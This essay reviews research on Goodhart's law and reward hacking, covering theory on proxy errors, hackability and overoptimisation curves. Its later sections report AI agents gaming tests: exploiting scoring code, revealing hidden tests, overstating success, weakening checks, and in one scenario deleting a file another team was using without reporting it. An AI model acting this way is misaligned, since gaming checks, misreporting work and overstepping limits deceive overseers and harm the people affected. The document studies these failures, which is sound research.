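Nobody knows the true utility of each answer, so a reward model's errors can't be observed directly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso instead examined the rewards, reasoning that light-tailed rewards usually mean light-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B.

The Pythia model's rewards for 30,000 random strings of text were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The shape of the distribution of Starling's rewards for random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model.

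These two models showed little sign of the heavy tails that the theorem requires. That is mildly reassuring, but both models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The result is also hard to reconcile with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 finding that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true performance. If the errors in such models are light-tailed, the theorem implies that this shouldn't happen unless the errors depend on the utility. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think the errors do depend on it, and that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike.

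An example adapted from one of their footnotes shows how dependence between ability and test error can make stronger selection worsen the outcome, even without heavy tails. Suppose the employer's test measures ability exactly for applicants below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for everyone in between. The error averages zero at every level of ability. If the employer shortlists everyone who scores above 1, their expected ability is 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 4 lowers it to 0.32, because almost nobody has an ability above 4 and so nearly everyone who passes has an ability between −1 and 1 and a large positive error.

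As the employer raises the bar further, expected ability rises slowly again towards 1, because applicants near the top of the middle group need slightly less luck to clear it. (The footnote gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.) If the same errors applied to everyone regardless of ability, expected ability would keep rising with the bar.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case and redefines the other two. In both papers, the proxy is the goal plus an error, and optimising means keeping only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

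In the benign case, the proxy becomes less and less informative about the differences between the remaining options, but the expected goal still rises towards its maximum. The standard example is a normally distributed goal with a normally distributed error, and the employer's original test is also benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that the case can remain benign even when the goal and the error are dependent. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, raising a high threshold by one point raises the expected goal by about (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). This is positive whenever *a* + *c* is positive, that is, whenever the proxy and the goal were positively correlated before selection. They assume that the goal has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees this correlation.

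In the weak case, the expected goal has a limit below its maximum, however high the threshold. Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.2. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it further cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor. The expected goal among the options that pass therefore stays at 0.81, so more selection neither improves the outcome nor makes it worse.

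The picture changes if the same goal has a power-law error. Suppose the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value *x* with probability (0.1/*x*)³:

| Threshold | Share of options that pass | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.53 |

Selection works very well at first, but making it stricter eventually undoes almost all of the benefit. Raising the threshold from 2 to 10 cuts the chance of passing by a factor of 729 for an option with a goal value of 1, but by a factor of only 125 for an option with a goal value of 0. As the threshold rises without limit, the selected options become no better than a random draw. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a general version of this result, which applies to independent errors if, roughly, the error's tail is heavier than the goal's by more than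 a factor of *t*.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this example strong because the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. But Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definition makes it weak, because the expected goal falls back to its average but not below it. A case that is weak by this definition can therefore still involve a large loss compared with stopping at the right moment.

In the strong case, the expected goal falls to its minimum. In the example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller, as if the least able applicants had the best tricks for passing the test. If the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², options that score above 30 have an expected goal of about 0.001. With a lighter tail, where the probability is 1/*x*³, the expected goal is only about 0.00004. Lighter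 tails usually help, but here a lighter tail lowers the expected goal because huge errors are rarer, and the options that still have one are those with an even smaller goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the proxy is optimised harder. The proxy's error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Checking only the mean and variance of the error would therefore not reveal the problem.

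A heavy tail sometimes helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 among the very top scorers. An investor looking for the rare company that will grow a thousandfold may be in this position, if company success has a heavier tail than forecast errors.

### Which proxies are safe to push

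When a proxy's errors are random, raising the proxy score an option must reach improves the true outcome if it removes bad options faster than good ones. This happens when the errors are independent of the true value and have a tail thinner than exponential, as normal errors do. It also happens when the errors are independent and the true value has a heavier power-law tail than they do. More optimisation can make the true outcome worse when independent errors have much heavier tails than the true value, or when the largest errors fall on the options with the least of what people want.

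A proxy that omits some features is safe to optimise if the optimiser can't trade those features away. It may also be acceptable if people would still be better off than they are now with those features at their worst, though stopping earlier might be better still. It is unsafe if an omitted feature matters, competes for resources with the measured ones and could get much worse. Neth considers stopping once the true outcome starts to decline, but this requires someone who can tell that it has.

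A high correlation between proxy and goal isn't enough to make strong selection safe. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that selection can backfire once it keeps a smaller share of options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation. This threshold is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule is far too pessimistic in other settings. In one of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail but a thinner one than the error's, harm appeared only when selecting around the top one in four million.

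El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimated how much users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available gave 56,539. The formula for satisfaction has a very sharp peak, which makes extreme gaps likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

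These conditions are hard to check in advance because they concern extreme scores, for which there is little data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point beforehand, and that the strong case is plausibly the default. The first claim is convincing for any proxy whose errors nobody has characterised. The second needs more support, because not knowing how the errors behave isn't evidence that they behave in the worst way.

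## Would a better proxy solve the problem?

If errors in the proxy cause proxy failure, a proxy with fewer errors solves the problem as long as it is accurate for everything the optimiser might choose. This remedy is much less reliable if the proxy is accurate only on average, or only for behaviour people have already seen.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the expected true reward of a policy *π*, and *J*₂(*π*) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ with

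*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

In other words, switching from *π*′ to *π* raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone but are worth only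 2.5.

These verdicts assume that the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 1/3 and an expected true reward of 1/2. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the worse policy has the higher proxy reward.

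Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in these frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because it still allows small changes in every direction.

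For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor rates them all equally, provided the policies don't all behave identically. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is such a list. But the guarantee covers only the policies on the list, and training usually adjusts a model's probabilities gradually, which is closer to the continuous case.

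Unhackability is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's reward can fail it because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a threshold on the true reward instead. Its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions* derives a guarantee against this for its method, which uses feedback to correct a proxy. A guarantee is therefore more realistic if the aim is only to do no worse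 than a known starting point.

### A small average error is not enough

A proxy might also be safe enough if its errors are small, but this depends on where someone measures them. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a chatbot's answers. All but one in a thousand are ordinary, and the reward model scores those perfectly. The rest are confident nonsense, which it badly overrates. The developer then chooses between two policies:

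| Policy | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always give ordinary answers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always give confident nonsense | 0 | 0.8 |

The average error on the training data is only 0.0008, but choosing the higher score lowers true reward by 0.7. If the nonsense made up one answer in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the loss would be the same. The average is measured on what the chatbot used to do, and optimisation can make the chatbot do something all the time that it used to do rarely.

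Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this gap can persist however much data there is. They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and estimated the weights from people's comparisons of answers. With *n* comparisons, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Yet for every sample size there are cases in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. The gap can remain while the error shrinks because the error measure gives little weight to differences between answers that are rarely compared in the data.

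Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general bound on the loss. Let *f* be the goal, *f̂* the proxy and *x*\* the best option. An optimiser that maximises *f̂* loses at most

min over *x* of [*f*(*x*\*) − *f̂*(*x*)] + max over *x* of [*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)].

The first term is small if the proxy gives a fair score to at least one good option, but the second is small only if the proxy doesn't greatly overrate *any* option. For the chatbot, the first term is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 and the second is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so the bound is 0.7, which equals the actual loss. Underrating the nonsense by 0.8 would have caused no loss.

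A better proxy does help if it is accurate for every option. If the proxy is never wrong by more than *ε*, each term in the bound is at most *ε*, so the loss is at most 2*ε*. Optimising a proxy that is always within 0.05 of the truth therefore loses at most 0.1, even if the proxy is hackable in the strict sense. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) similarly proves that the loss from optimising one reward function instead of another goes to zero as the EPIC distance, a measure of how much they differ, goes to zero. The hard part is establishing that the proxy is accurate for options nobody has tried. Both Zhu and colleagues and Buckman and colleagues therefore recommend pessimism, which means marking down options with little data behind them. This changes how the optimiser uses the proxy and doesn't require a better one.

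Better accuracy can make training less effective. Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model with perfect rankings can still train a chatbot very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the chatbot is likely to produce. The minimum training time for a given improvement scales with the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the minimum ten times longer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread out. Low variance slows training, but a less accurate proxy still carries a greater risk of reward hacking.

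### How much information a safe proxy needs

A designer might try to remove the dangerous errors by describing the goal in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets a lower limit on how much detail that would take. In the paper's model, the designer gives the agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

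Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the goal. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent optimises the best reward function that contains no information about the goal. This agent might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary aim. They are interested in cases where the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety *threshold* between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

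The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let *a* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, *V* the threshold, and *q* the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

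bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities *V* and *q*. With *V* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, it is 2.33 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

The first factor is so large because the proxy has to identify many good outcomes. Pointing to one takes little information, but that outcome is probably unattainable, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, Marklund and colleagues sort all outcomes at random into 1/*a* groups, here a million, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. For this to go well often enough, the proxy needs an average of 2.33 bits of information about each group. Because the groups are independent,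 the bits add up across all million groups.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Threshold *V* | *q* | Attainability *a* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 0.74 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.64 million bits |
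| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.21 million bits |

The requirement depends most on attainability. Dividing attainability by a thousand multiplies the requirement by a thousand, while reducing *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies it by only 2.4. The requirement also depends on the standard deviation. If 0.01 were the primordial value alone and the standard deviation were 0.1, *q* would be 0.06 and the requirement would fall to 1.07 million bits.

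A requirement of 2.33 million bits isn't prohibitive, since it is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. If all the information came from people choosing between two answers, the designer would need at least 2.33 million choices, because each supplies at most one bit. Collecting them would be expensive but possible, and text the system had already learned from could supply some of the information. The formula gives only a minimum, so the real requirement could be much higher.

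Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. They discuss a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, where an outcome is the full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the formula measures the information needed to find *some* good outcome, which can be much less than it takes to write one out. At a threshold of 0.5, the bracket reaches a terabyte only if *q* is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good outcomes might be that rare among all possible strings of log data, because almost all of those strings are gibberish, but calculating *q* this way treats every string as a separate case.

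The theorem does treat them separately, because it assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. An agent that learned that one blackout is bad would then learn nothing about an identical blackout a second later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes with the same true reward into cells. The rewards of different cells are independent, and *a* becomes the attainability of a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

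If they aren't, the requirement is much smaller. Suppose each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. With 1,000 outcomes in every cell, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330, and with a million outcomes per cell it falls below 4. For the energy grid, "the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the safety tests" covers an enormous variety of log files, and a capable agent could probably bring about at least one of them. But the theorem assumes that the agent already knows the cells, and telling it what counts as tampering may take most of the effort.

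The theorem is therefore better evidence that complete specification can be very demanding than that it is impossible. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it, and that feedback during operation would reduce how much they have to get right at the start.

### A poor proxy can still help a limited optimiser

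Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the uninformed policies that achieve the contemporary value and moves away from them only gradually. It maximises *λ* × expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from this starting point, so a larger *λ* means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive *λ* will give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. When outcomes and policies are finite in number, the result requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

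Their proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple *k* of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise cancels out on average for the first small step, so the true-reward term determines the step's direction. As *λ* rises from 0, the expected true reward initially increases at a rate of *k* times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If there are two such policies, one worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With *k* = 0.1, the initial gain is only 0.001 per unit of *λ*. The theorem guarantees some gain but doesn't specify how large it is or when to stop.

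### Whether there is a final proxy to aim for

All these results assume that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *nostalgebraist* (2020) quotes an argument against this assumption, called "recursive Goodhart's law", from the blogger of that name. Showing that pursuing a measure makes things worse requires a standard for "worse", but any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own. Demski added in the comments that people who write down a "true goal" and a "proxy" have probably written down two proxies of different quality.

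Another commenter, Brendan Long, objected that a goal can be clear even if nobody can measure it. For example, he wanted a charity to reduce actual COVID-19 cases, but a charity judged on official figures might bribe people not to report them. Sotala replied that reducing cases is a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that this chain eventually leads to something without a clear definition. Manheim thought that part of the difficulty came from conflicting wishes rather than Goodhart's law. A child with one dollar who wants everything in a sweet shop, for example, will be unhappy with any purchase.

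A commenter called betulaster gave a different reply. As a student, betulaster had passed exams by studying past papers, felt guilty, and confessed to a professor. The professor answered that cheating on a well-designed exam takes so much intelligence that the student could have passed honestly. On this view, a proxy can be good enough without being the true goal. This is plausible if the examiner can anticipate what students will do. In Skalse's terms, the exam is safe for a limited set of policies, and a more capable optimiser may find policies outside that set.

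The regress argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will reach a final, perfect proxy, but some proxies are still better than others. People can tell, without a complete definition of learning, that an exam with unseen questions measures learning better than one whose answers teachers have already drilled.

### Finding the breaking point in advance

Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can know beforehand how far it is safe to optimise an imperfect proxy. They base this on two sources of error. First, training would not fully achieve even a perfect objective, because models have limited capacity, training data are incomplete and the search stops early. Second, the objective is only a proxy for the developer's intentions, and they conclude that nobody can know how the gap between the two behaves at the extremes.

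Imperfect training adds another source of error, but it may also produce a weaker optimiser that stops before it does serious damage. The theorem about bits does not cover this case, because it assumes an agent that maximises its proxy exactly.

The conclusion about the breaking point is too strong. Even without a formula for the goal, developers can compare the proxy with careful human judgement as they increase the optimisation pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how they could use these measurements. It assumes an *error envelope*, a known limit on how far the proxy can be from the truth at each distance from the base policy. If the limit is 0.1 at some distance, and a policy within that distance has a proxy value of 0.8, its true value is at least 0.7. A developer could then keep optimising as long as this guaranteed value stayed above the base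 policy's.

Someone still has to establish the envelope, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats as a separate empirical problem. Ordinary testing could easily miss the chatbot's one-in-a-million nonsense, and an envelope based on those tests would be too narrow. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that the breaking point cannot be found from the proxy alone, and that estimates of it may be badly wrong. But their remedy, a limit on optimisation that leaves a safety margin, also needs such an estimate, because without one nobody can tell whether a particular limit comes before or after the breaking point.

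## What has proxy optimisation done in AI systems?

Measuring how well a language model achieves the goal as it is optimised for a proxy requires many expensive human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Their models are now old, but later researchers have repeatedly used their method.

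### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues called the large model the "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Each smaller model served as a proxy for the goal, which was the gold model's score. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

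One of their two methods was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between this procedure and the base policy is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The KL divergence grows very slowly with the number of answers. Four answers give 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and 60,000 give only 10. The other method, reinforcement learning, can reach a much larger divergence because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

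With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves to the gold score, measured from the base policy's average:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how fast the score climbs at the start, and *β* sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The curve for best-of-*n* sampling peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, it looks like this:

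| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Best-of-*n* sampling achieves more than half of the maximum gain with four answers and over 90% with 64. Sampling 40 times as many answers as needed to reach the maximum loses less than a tenth of the gain. A better proxy, with *β* at 0.1, would double the maximum gain, but best-of-*n* sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach it.

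Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores, and the fitted values changed smoothly with size, so a developer could estimate the peak for one size from the others. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model had less to gain because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so it didn't overoptimise sooner.

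In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold score would have kept rising if the proxies' only errors had been normally distributed noise, as in the employer's test. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal mechanism. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, and keep favouring longer answers far beyond the length at which they stop improving.

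If this explanation is right, periodically training a new reward model on fresh answers should help. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, their formula predicts a gain of 1.23 from moving a distance of 4 against a single reward model, and a total gain of 4 from four moves of distance 1, each against a new reward model. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail for very short moves.

The gold standard was itself a model, which limits what can be concluded from the curves. If the gold model overrated long answers, padding would have counted as improvement. The curves measure how far small reward models drift from a large one, without measuring the gap between the large one and what people want. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble each other. If they share mistakes, the proxies would look safer when checked against a gold model than when checked against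 people's judgements.

Some evidence comes from human judges. OpenAI, in an explainer on these methods, reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective started to fall. For WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of just four answers gave people noticeably better results. In these cases the proxy remained useful under a fair amount of optimisation.

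Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons of answers, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data as a variable. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, attainable performance grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. When log *M* is smaller, moving further from the base policy gains nothing, and more data helps only slowly. Doubling performance would then require quadrupling log *M*, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion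 parameters very well, but the gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

### A legal model that stopped answering

When a task has a known right answer, researchers can compare proxy and goal without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The goal was a correct answer, but the proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of correctness. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The number of correct answers on 320 test questions fell from 160 to 23.

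Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers. The model gave a properly formatted answer to 288 questions before training and to only 35 afterwards. It got 23 of those 35 right, a slightly better rate than before, but 35 answers are too few to show an improvement. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the proxy kept rewarding length past the point where the system cut the text off, so the extra text pushed the answer past the cutoff. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

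The researchers made this proxy bad on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often developers make such mistakes. It does show how hard it is to predict what form a failure will take, because someone reading the proxy's formula would probably have expected wordy wrong answers rather than no answers.

Milder errors of this kind have reached products. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins oddly often. OpenAI had trained a reward model to recognise a "nerdy" personality it wanted to offer. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so training made such mentions more frequent. OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to train further models, which spread the behaviour.

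Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this feature-level exploitation, a category in which they also include long-windedness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Environment-level exploitation, at the other end of their scale, is when the AI changes the tests, tools or logs that people use to check its work. They consider reward hacking an inevitable result of reducing complex goals to a simple score. That goes too far, because a simple score can still rank the available options correctly, as one point per room could for the cleaning robot.

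### Agents that cheat on tests

Environment-level exploitation requires a system that can act on its surroundings, as AI agents can. These are language models that use tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. Developers often train and test them on programming tasks, where the goal is working software and the proxy is a set of automatic checks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found agents getting impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models rejected such strategies when asked about them, so they apparently knew that users didn't want this. Telling them not to do it had little effect. Rogero reproduces METR's figures for one comparison of prompts, in which the original instructions led to reward hacking 80% of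 the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Asking for only methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Some of Sol's submissions contained code to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR got a different answer for each way of counting these attempts:

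| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR used the share of tasks on which Sol passed the checks as a proxy for what Sol can do. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. Some of the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to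 approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, means that Sol often finished long programming tasks within the rules, so the checks measured real work much of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic.

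An AI agent can also score highly on a benchmark, which is a proxy for its ability to complete tasks, without completing any. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an audit led by Hao Wang at the University of California, Berkeley. The team built an agent to exploit weaknesses in how eight well-known agent benchmarks are scored. It scored 100% or very nearly 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task.

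But the Berkeley team designed its agent to do this. The audit shows that an agent can score highly on these benchmarks without any ability at the tasks, but it doesn't show how published scores were achieved. Rogero cites a check of ordinary runs by Cursor, a company that makes programming software, in which an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution might satisfy a user with a broken program, but it makes the score useless as a measure of the model's programming ability.

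### Reward-hacking rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on several kinds of risk, including reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that its reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The rates vary enormously:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
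|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent's goal was to free up storage that several teams shared without disrupting their work. The proxy was the amount of space freed. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

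The test is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be partly luck, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gives slightly different figures, with rates from 0.7% to 9.5% for the five OpenAI and Anthropic models it lists as lowest. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

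Researchers who study reward hacking usually pick tasks with a loophole, since they would learn little from tasks without one, so a rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that a model cheats in most of its everyday work. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately built a programming environment in which agents could easily hack the tests. Transluce, another group that studies AI behaviour, looked at records of real coding sessions. According to Rogero's summary, agents quite often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the records contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. That is much lower than most of the tracker's rates, but it would still be a lot for a tool that people use all day.

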